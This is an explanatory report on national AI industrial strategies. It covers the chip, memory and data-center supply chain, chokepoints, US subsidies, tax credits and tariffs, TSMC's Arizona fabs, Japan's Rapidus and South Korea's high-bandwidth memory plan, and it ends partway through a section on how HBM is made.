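# National AI Industrial Strategies: Chips, Memory, Data Centers and Robots

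## The AI hardware supply chain and who makes each part

A national AI industrial strategy is a government's plan to bring AI hardware onto its own territory, including chip factories, data centers and, increasingly, the robots that AI controls. It is a form of industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries. South Korea, the United States, China and the European Union all had such a strategy in 2026. Depending on the country, the government pays companies to build, taxes imports or restricts exports. The spending reflects a belief that controlling this infrastructure gives a country a more lasting advantage than leading in AI models, the trained programs that run on it.

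AI hardware provides compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, processors that do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Because accelerators differ in speed, researchers count compute in units of a reference chip. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU accelerator can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for all accelerators sold up to its publication at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These figures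 are based on chip specifications, which real chips seldom reach, and most of the underlying sales estimates have an error range that spans a factor of about two.

No country makes all of this hardware by itself.

### One accelerator, from design to use

Engineers write code specifying what an accelerator's circuits should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates the code into standard circuit elements, places them on the chip, routes billions of wires between them and checks the result. Three companies supply most of these tools: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85% of a market worth about $18 billion a year.

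Most companies that design accelerators with this software own no factories. Nvidia leads them, but its share depends on the measure. The technology site Gizmodo puts it at 90% of the AI GPU market. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts it at just over 60% of all AI chip compute, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. The two figures are compatible because Google's and Amazon's accelerators are not GPUs, and Google has kept most of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on TPUs. Nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute therefore consists of TPUs that Google owns, which GPU sales figures exclude. Of the five large designers that Epoch AI tracks, four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one, Huawei, is Chinese.

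The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, mostly with machines built by other companies. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new material and check for defects. Building up all the layers takes hundreds of steps. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines for it. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values that year's equipment market at $136.2 billion, including $27.5 billion for ASML. The next four largest suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

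Most accelerators come from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. It took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* arrives at 73% for TSMC. Both firms count chips of every sort, down to the ones that manage power in a laptop, so neither figure is a share of AI chips as such. TSMC's hold on those is probably tighter still: TrendForce reports that demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines full. (Such labels name generations of chipmaking, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

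DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, cannot send data across a circuit board fast enough to keep an AI accelerator busy. Memory makers therefore stack DRAM dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and the two largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. In *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, the Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports a rough estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on regional export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion.

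Advanced packaging combines the logic chip, which does the calculating, and several HBM stacks into a single unit by mounting them on a shared base with dense, fine wiring. One bad stack can ruin an expensive assembly, so yield, the share of manufactured chips or stacks that work, is very important. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, followed by Samsung, Intel and specialist packaging companies. Counterpoint Research found that supply was still tight in the second quarter.

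After packaging, server makers fit accelerators onto boards with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and then fill racks with them. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly, a business with more competitors and thinner margins than chipmaking. The racks go into data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as the accelerators inside it. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

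AI models run on this hardware. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading models, while Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Robots use models trained in data centers and usually carry a smaller chip for decisions that cannot wait for a response over a network. They also need motors, gears and sensors, which come from different suppliers, many of them Japanese, European and Chinese.

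The table lists market shares but has no rows for packaging, servers, models or robots. A separate share for packaging is hard to calculate because TSMC sells it together with wafers, and models compete on test scores and users more than in one market with one total. The DRAM row uses TrendForce's third-quarter figures, as reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

| Step | Leaders (home country) | Share | What the share measures | Source |
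|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany/US) | over 85% together | Market for design tools, 2026 report | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | over 60% | Total AI chip compute, early 2026 | *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* |
| All chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands) | about 20% | Revenue, 2025 | Calculated from TechInsights |
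| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Sole supplier, 2025 | TechInsights |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| DRAM | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea); Micron (US) | 37.8%; 28.7%; 20.6% | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 박 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%; 33%; 18% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
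| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% together | AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

### Why so few companies do each step

High fixed costs favor the chipmakers with the most customers, which can spread those costs most thinly and then have the most money for the next generation. A set of masks, the master patterns from which a fab prints a leading-edge chip, costs about $40 million according to Kundojjala and colleagues. That adds $4,000 to each chip in a run of ten thousand and $40 in a run of a million. A mistake that forces a second attempt costs another $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months. Fabs have far larger fixed costs to spread. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* gives TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 as $56 billion. That is about four times the annual sales of the runner-up,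 Samsung's foundry business, which took in $3.26 billion in the second quarter, or about $13 billion a year at that pace.

Money cannot quickly buy all the skill needed to make AI hardware, because much of it comes only from production. Economists call this effect a learning curve: unit cost falls as a maker's cumulative output grows, in chipmaking largely because yield rises. In the 2-nanometer generation, reaching the market first did not mean being able to make the chips well in quantity. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it did not expect the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometer chip until the third. Yet Samsung's share of foundry revenue slipped in the second quarter, and Counterpoint Research describes better 2-nanometer yield as the company's main target. This evidence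 is early, since orders take a year or more to show up in revenue, and foundry figures leave out Intel's first 2-nanometer product because it was one of Intel's own processors.

In the memory industry, a lead in experience can shrink quickly. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later. Over the same year, the Chinese company CXMT's share of the much larger DRAM market rose from 4% to 10%, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung has made DRAM for decades, and CXMT had made it for years with state funding. A shortage also helped, because DRAM revenue grew 385% in those twelve months and any company with working capacity could sell its output. The learning curve seems to hold back newcomers much more than experienced rivals.

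Foundries and design-software companies jointly develop the technical rulebook for each new process about 24 months before production starts, and foundries specify which checking tools a customer must use before they will accept a design. At the 3-nanometer generation, the rulebook has more than 25,000 rules. A chip designer who changes one tool has to repeat every later stage of the work. This helps explain why, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, more than 95% of customers stay with their supplier each year. In an interview from the chipmakers' association SEMI, an industry expert said that customers were not dissatisfied enough with existing tools to give start-ups an opening, and that a tool already in use is hard to displace. Suppliers and customers are now also forming ownership ties, such as Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Synopsys in December 2025, recorded by the technology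 market analyst ABI Research.

Companies can lose leading positions in the supply chain. In the 1980s and 1990s, Nikon and Canon of Japan together held roughly 70 to 80% of the lithography market, according to approximate figures in the anonymous online history *The Globalized Industry*. They lost their lead when the technology changed. Around 2002 the industry had to choose how to print finer lines, and ASML backed the method that won, projecting light through a film of water. Nikon later dropped out of EUV and Canon pursued a different technique, leaving ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. A rival that only improved the older type of machine would have taken much longer to overtake Nikon.

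### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can halt production at the companies that depend on it. ASML is the standard example. If it stopped shipping to a country, chipmakers there could keep using their existing EUV machines, at least until they needed ASML's spare parts and engineers. They could also buy older deep ultraviolet machines, which Nikon, Canon and China's SMEE also make, and print the finest layers in several passes, which would take longer and lower yields. But they could not add capacity for the most advanced chips on terms close to their competitors'. The cutoff would limit growth first and reduce existing output only later. By contrast, an accelerator maker cut off from HBM would have to stop production as soon as its stock ran out.

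How much customers depend on a supplier is better judged by what they could do immediately if it refused to sell, and how long a substitute would take, than by its market share. ASML receives only about a fifth of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, but every maker of the most advanced chips depends on it. TSMC has a far larger share of its own market, but Samsung and Intel offer an alternative, though a worse and smaller one for now. ASML itself relies on the German company ZEISS for the mirrors in its EUV machines. *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Lithography Market* (2026), a report from the market-research firm MarketsandMarkets, calls ZEISS's position "strategically irreplaceable". ASML also makes the machines' light source in California, which is one reason American export rules can apply to a Dutch product.

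A supplier at a bottleneck in the supply chain can profit by raising prices instead of refusing to sell, so buyers can still get the part. *"엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다* (이, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, but that the company expected its gross margin to slip to between 71 and 72% because memory had become so expensive. Samsung and SK Hynix had gained bargaining power over the most powerful buyer in the industry.

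### Making, owning and denying

When politicians talk about leading in AI hardware, they may mean one of three goals. The first is to make a part domestically, so that the factory, jobs and skills are at home. The second is to own the facilities that use the part, so that the country's companies, researchers and army have compute whatever happens abroad. The third is to be able to deny the part to others.

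A country can have one part of the AI supply chain without the others. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, but most of it goes into data centers owned by American companies. Those companies own most of the world's compute, but the great majority of their chips are made in Taiwan. The Netherlands has no fab for leading-edge logic chips and no AI company on the scale of the American ones, yet it is the only country that makes the EUV lithography machines that leading-edge chipmakers need. A facility can also be in one country and belong to a company from another. TSMC's Arizona factory is in the United States, but the know-how belongs to a Taiwanese company. When an American cloud company opens a data center near Frankfurt, the building is in Germany, but much of the control over its use stays in America.

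Supporting domestic production and denying parts to rivals can work against each other. When a government blocks sales of a part to a rival, the maker loses a customer and the rival has a reason to build its own. This has already begun in chipmaking equipment, where TechInsights found that Chinese suppliers benefited as foreign ones pulled back after the American-led export restrictions. A government that pays for domestic fabs and also bans sales abroad shrinks the market those fabs need to recover their costs. Doing both may still be right, but only if denial is worth more than the lost sales.

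Whether any of the three is worth its price depends on whether a lead in this hardware lasts longer, or matters more, than a lead in models. A hardware lead seems harder to copy, since a fab takes years to build and longer to run well, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. But a lead in accelerators shrinks quickly without continued buying. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that owned every accelerator on Earth and then stopped buying would hold about a tenth of the world's compute two years later. Even a country that stayed ahead in chips for a decade might gain little from it if better algorithms let others do the same work with far fewer chips.

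## Subsidies, tax credits, equity stakes and tariffs: how the United States brings chip factories home

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China claims the island and could blockade it. Taiwan also has frequent earthquakes and imports almost all of its fuel. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips finer than 10 nanometers, South Korea had the other 8%, and the United States had none. Bown and Wang (2024) list the risk of concentrating production in East Asia among the concerns that go beyond industrial policy's usual aims of market share and technological leadership.

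Since 2022 the US government has tried to move some chip production to the country with grants, a tax credit, part-ownership of a chipmaker and tariffs.

### The economic case for paying for a fab

One argument for subsidies starts from the learning curve, which puts a new chipmaker at a disadvantage. The usual formula is

cost = c1 × Q^(−b)

where c1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Whenever Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If it falls by 20% with each doubling, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. A rival with a quarter of the leader's cumulative output is two doublings behind, so its unit cost is 1/0.8², or 1.56 times the leader's. It spends 56% more on every chip and has to sell at the leader's price. A subsidy can cover the difference until the rival has made enough chips to catch up.

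Early losses alone don't justify a subsidy, because private investors should be willing to cover them if a company can expect to earn them back. The case for government support depends on benefits that the company doesn't count. One possibility is spillovers. If other firms learn from a company's production, it gets only part of the benefit and will produce too little. Another is security of supply, which a customer choosing the cheapest chip has little reason to pay for.

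Security can justify a domestic fab even if it always costs more than one in Taiwan. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of losing Taiwan's chips, and the loss would cost the American economy $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. Domestic fabs that prevented half of the damage would be worth $5 billion a year as insurance, and fabs that prevented a thirtieth would be worth about $330 million. Nobody knows the real probability, but whatever it is, the value of the insurance depends on how much of the missing supply the fabs could replace.

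### What economists have measured

Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested the learning argument on DRAM in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that each company chose its output with its rivals' output in mind. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience. Most of the decline came from higher yields, as the share of faulty chips could be as high as 90% early in a generation's production and drop below 10% with practice.

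Irwin and Klenow also found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, and that it made no measurable difference whether the rival was in the same country. Learning from rivals narrows the cost gap in the example above. Suppose the leader has made four million chips and its only rival one million, and each chip made by the other firm counts as 0.3 of one's own. The leader then has the experience of 4.3 million chips and the rival that of 2.2 million, so the rival's costs are about 24% higher instead of 56%. But if learning crosses borders this easily, subsidizing a company also helps its foreign rivals, and Irwin and Klenow concluded that their results did not support favoring domestic firms.

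More recent evidence covers logic chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, analyzes 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought from foundries between 2004 and 2019. When the model let a foundry learn only from its own output of the same generation, costs fell by 4.5% per doubling of experience. Adding its experience with other generations raised the figure to 12%, and adding the experience of foundries abroad raised it to 22%. The first estimate is low because latecomers such as China entered with prices already below the leaders', and those prices then fell slowly, which looks like slow learning in a model without spillovers. The paper interprets the low starting prices as a sign that the latecomers had already learned from others.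 An additional wafer made abroad added only about a seventh as much to a foundry's learning as one of its own, but many more wafers were made abroad.

Goldberg and colleagues think these spillovers travel through shared customers, equipment suppliers such as ASML, licenses and engineers who change jobs, and that firms or governments can close any of these routes. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Their data stop in 2019, before most of today's leading-edge production began, so the 22% is best read as a figure for ordinary foundry work. Spillovers may well be weaker for the chip generations that AI accelerators use, which only a handful of firms produce.

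All this favors inviting the leader over building a rival to it. Economists disagree about how well experience transfers between a company's plants. Irwin and Klenow cite IBM engineers who found that yield improvements spread quickly from one plant to another, and a study of Japanese firms that found only partial transfer. TSMC's experience in Arizona fits the engineers' account, since yields at its first fab there are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

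### Grants, the tax credit and the Intel stake

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, mostly as grants that the Commerce Department pays out as a company reaches agreed milestones. A grant reduces how much a company must risk before it has sold a chip. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion, Intel up to $7.9 billion and Samsung up to $4.7 billion. TSMC's award was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, and is 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to spend.

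The tax credit has become much more valuable than the grants. The CHIPS Act let companies claim 25% of what they spent on fab buildings and equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in July 2025 for facilities that enter service from 2026. Officials do not have to choose recipients, and the total is not capped. A company with too little profit to use the credit can receive it as a payment. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion in Taiwan and $30 billion in the United States. The American fab would cost its owner $22.5 billion with the 25% credit and $19.5 billion with the 35% credit, less than the one in Taiwan. The credit does not offset higher wages and running costs afterwards. If every dollar of TSMC's $265 billion qualified, the credit would come to about $93 billion, fourteen times its grant. The real sum will be smaller, because land and offices do not qualify and the 2025 law kept the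 requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 27 days before the deadline, which may have influenced the timing.

The government treated Intel differently by taking a stake in the company. In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue it 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price of $24.80, which gave the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Intel had already won all of this money, $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion through a program to make chips for the military. It could have had the money without giving up any shares if it met its milestones, but the deal gave it the grant money at once. The government also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's holding in its own foundry business falls below 51%. This makes a sale of the foundry business less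 likely, because it would cost Intel's other shareholders extra. A drawback of the stake is that the government now owns part of one competitor in an industry it regulates, subsidizes and buys from.

### Tariffs, and the agreement with Taiwan

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department considers a threat to national security. On January 14, 2026, President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips. According to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers only chips within two small ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips for American data centers, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer electronics, civilian industry or government are exempt.

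The chips still subject to the tariff are those bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and new export licensing rules require an independent laboratory in the United States to test each chip before it goes to a Chinese buyer. Bringing the chip in for the test triggers the tariff, and customs does not refund the duty when the chip leaves. In effect, the tariff is the 25% fee that Trump had said he wanted on sales to China, and it gives no one a reason to build a fab in the United States.

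The threat of a much broader tariff gives chipmakers a reason to build in the United States. Trump said in January that he might later impose significant tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, with lower rates for companies that invest in American production. A chipmaker that sells $10 billion of imported chips a year in the United States would pay up to $2.5 billion a year under a 25% tariff. If a $20 billion fab exempted it from the tariff, and cost $13 billion after the tax credit, the fab could pay for itself in a little over five years. But the company must believe that the tariff will come and will last, and it has some reason to doubt this. Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries lost their legal basis in 2026. Their replacement, under a different trade law, put Taiwan's rate at 10% from July 24, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限*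 (2026).

The day after the January tariff, the United States and Taiwan announced an agreement that used the tariff threat as leverage. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help suppliers follow them. The United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the companies' $250 billion included $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025, so at most $150 billion of the investment was new.

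The agreement sets a quota for chips. A Taiwanese company building American capacity can import 2.5 times that capacity free of any Section 232 duty during construction, and 1.5 times once the fab is running. A company that builds a fab for one million wafers a year can import 2.5 million wafers during construction, then 1.5 million while making one million in America. The total stays the same, but the American share rises from nothing to 40%. Lutnick said his goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. For now the quota is worth little to TSMC, because the tariff hardly applies to its products.

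The United States had still not imposed the broader tariff by September. A review that could have ended the data-center exemption was due on July 1, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had not published it by late August. On September 2 Lutnick said that the administration was preparing a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty and others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Threatening the broader tariff for most of a year may have been more useful to the United States than imposing it would have been, since companies kept announcing investments while AI builders went on importing chips almost untaxed.

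### What has been promised and what has been built

TSMC's announced total for Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The last increase covers four more facilities and brings the planned number of fabs and packaging plants to 12. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the increase to the January agreement.

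At the groundbreaking on December 4, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of a $100 billion investment, and Trump announced a new total of $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) and the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) both reported the $100 billion as new money. TSMC told Reuters the same day that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the official total was still $265 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). In *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) describes Lutnick using the lower figure twice in his speech, until Trump leaned over and corrected him.

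Even the lower figure is a plan, equal to nearly five years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the rate it planned for 2026. The state of the factories is a better guide to what the policy has achieved so far.

| Project | Earlier schedule | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 (4 nm) | Production in 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 | TSMC; City of Phoenix |
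| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 (3 nm) | Production in 2026 | Production due in the second half of 2027 | TSMC; Focus Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | | Equipment due in September 2027 | Chen |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 4 | | Site preparation in July 2026 | Chen |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Production in late 2024 | In 2024 Samsung moved the start to 2026 | Company plans |
| Intel Ohio, fab 1 | Production in 2025 | In 2025 Intel moved the start to 2030 or 2031 | Company plans |

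TSMC (2022) set dates for its first two Arizona fabs. It met the first, although in 2023 it had warned that a shortage of skilled workers would delay that fab to 2025. The second fab slipped to 2028, but in January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). Chen expected equipment to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

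The first fab now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it earned a profit of just under NT$19 billion on revenue of more than NT$40 billion, or about $1.3 billion (何, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, 2026). These accounts are a poor guide to the fab's running costs, because TSMC sets the prices its subsidiaries charge each other and American aid lowers the fab's recorded costs. In 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. TSMC expected its foreign fabs together to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later.

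TSMC's total revenue for that quarter was about NT$1.2 trillion, according to 何, so Arizona brought in a little over 3% of it. Chips of 7 nanometers and finer bring in around three quarters of TSMC's wafer revenue. Arizona makes only these chips, so its share of TSMC's advanced production is between 4 and 5%. Intel's plants add to the American share of the world's leading-edge chips, but they mostly make Intel's own processors. The Biden administration aimed to raise that share to 20% by 2030, and in 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity below 10 nanometers by 2032.

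TSMC's Arizona fabs protect the United States against a loss of Taiwanese supply less than their output suggests. TSMC still does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and some of the AI chips made in Arizona must be sent there to be packaged. If Taiwan were cut off tomorrow, plants elsewhere could not package anything close to the full volume of those chips. TSMC has begun building its first packaging plant in Arizona, and finishing it may add more to American security than building another fab would.

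Intel and Samsung have had more trouble than TSMC. Intel began making its 18A generation, which competes with TSMC's 2-nanometer chips, in Arizona in 2025, but its management said yields were high enough to supply customers but not yet to earn normal profits. It has slowed its Ohio project several times. Samsung reduced its Texas plans from $44 billion to $37 billion, and the government cut its grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion in response. Its prospects improved in July 2025, when Tesla ordered $16.5 billion of AI chips from the Texas plant. The difference between the companies is mostly due to customer demand. All three had grants and the same tax credit, but TSMC sped up when Nvidia and Apple asked for more, while Intel and Samsung slowed down until they had orders.

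### Rapidus, Japan's bet on a newcomer

Japan has paid TSMC to build in Kumamoto, much as the United States has in Arizona. It is also backing a riskier project, Rapidus, which eight large Japanese firms including Toyota and Sony founded in 2022. Rapidus plans to start with 2-nanometer chips, without having made any earlier generation. It licensed the process from IBM, built a fab in Hokkaido and showed its first working transistors in July 2025. It aims for mass production in 2027. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (some $11 billion), many times what the founders had put in.

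Estimates by Goldberg and colleagues give a rough idea of a newcomer's handicap. In their model, a wafer made by another country's foundry adds 0.14 times as much to a foundry's experience as a wafer it makes itself, and cost is inversely proportional to experience raised to the power of 0.36. A newcomer that had made no wafers would have about a seventh of the experience of a leader with a large output of the same generation, and about twice its cost. The leader's practice with older generations widens the gap. IBM cannot close it because it develops processes and no longer makes chips in volume.

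Rapidus plans to avoid competing on cost by offering small batches and fast delivery to customers that TSMC serves last. If this works, Japan will own a leading-edge chipmaker, which the United States cannot get by funding TSMC in Arizona. Most newcomers to chipmaking have needed decades and a great deal of public money, so Japan may be paying for a long time.

### Objections and replies

Some economists object that governments are bidding against one another. The European Union has passed its own Chips Act, and South Korea and Japan have raised their support. If every country pays for fabs, chipmakers may collect several subsidies while the world ends up with too much capacity. Goldberg and colleagues give some reasons to think this competition could be beneficial. If early production experience lowers costs the most, the world can be better off with several producers than with one, and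 buyers everywhere gain from lower prices and more competition. They have not yet published the simulations that would test this. Their estimates of past subsidies suggest that the competition is not new. Between 2004 and 2019, foundries in China had costs 4 to 7% below Taiwan's after allowing for wages and quality, as did those in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Europe and the United States. The paper attributes these gaps to subsidies, though they would also include the effect of anything else the model leaves out.

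A TSMC fab in Japan or Germany would survive a blockade of Taiwan as well as one in Arizona would. If allied governments trusted each other to keep shipping chips in a crisis, they could share the cost of a few fabs as insurance instead of each paying for its own. They compete for fabs instead, which suggests that they do not fully trust each other or that they also want the jobs.

Another objection is that the money pays companies for what they would have built anyway. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, and its biggest increases in investment came after its grant, when demand for AI chips was soaring. Supporters can reply that the 2020 announcement already referred to a commitment of federal and state support, and that demand for chips does not explain why TSMC would meet it from Arizona when its costs are lower and its best engineers are in Taiwan.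 Something offset those advantages, but the tax credit, the threat of tariffs and pressure from American customers all arrived at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. The grants cover 2.5% of the $265 billion, so it would be a mistake to credit them with most of it.

The third worry is that more expensive chips raise the cost of building AI data centers in the United States. *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security* (Mihalick, 2026) argues against broad tariffs for this reason. According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no duty. A 25% tariff on those imports would have come to $35.8 billion, nearly as much as all the manufacturing money in the CHIPS Act.

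Making chips in America costs AI builders far less than taxing imported ones. Nvidia's gross margin is a little over 70%, so everything that goes into an accelerator, including memory and packaging, comes to less than 30% of its price. If all of those inputs became 20% more expensive, Nvidia could pass on the increase by raising its prices 6%, and the rise would be much smaller if only the logic chip became more expensive. A tariff, by contrast, applies to the full price of the finished product, including Nvidia's margin. The administration seems to have noticed this, which would explain why it has kept the tariff exemption for data centers while threatening to end it.

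## High-bandwidth memory and South Korea's plan to keep its lead

The new American fabs mostly make logic chips, but AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea makes most of it. In June 2026 the South Korean government announced a plan to keep that lead. Its centerpiece is a pledge by SK Hynix and Samsung to spend 800 trillion won, more than the government's budget for the year, on four memory fabs in a region that has none.

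### Why accelerators wait for memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and performs two operations per parameter to produce a token. Nvidia's H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens, but its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough for only 48 tokens. With a single user, the processor would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

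Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users together, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the accelerator also stores intermediate results for every conversation and must reread them for each new token, so long documents and long chains of reasoning bring the waiting back.

The amount of data that memory can deliver depends on how many wires connect it to the processor and how fast each wire runs:

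bandwidth in bytes per second = wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

A common DDR5 memory module in an ordinary server has 64 data wires, each running at 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM3E, which still brings in most HBM revenue, has 1,024 wires running at about 9.2 billion bits a second, for a total of nearly 1,200 gigabytes a second. HBM4, which Samsung and SK Hynix are starting to ship in volume, doubles the number of wires to 2,048. A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires per stack, so they have to run a few millimeters through a base that the memory and the processor share.

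### How HBM is made

Memory makers start HBM on much the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, but they also etch thousands of narrow holes into each die and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power up and down the stack. The makers then grind down the back of the wafer until the copper shows through and the silicon is about 40 micrometers thick, roughly half the width of a human hair. Machines place eight or twelve of these dies on top of a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the processor, and solder the layers together. The finished stacks then go to advanced packaging.

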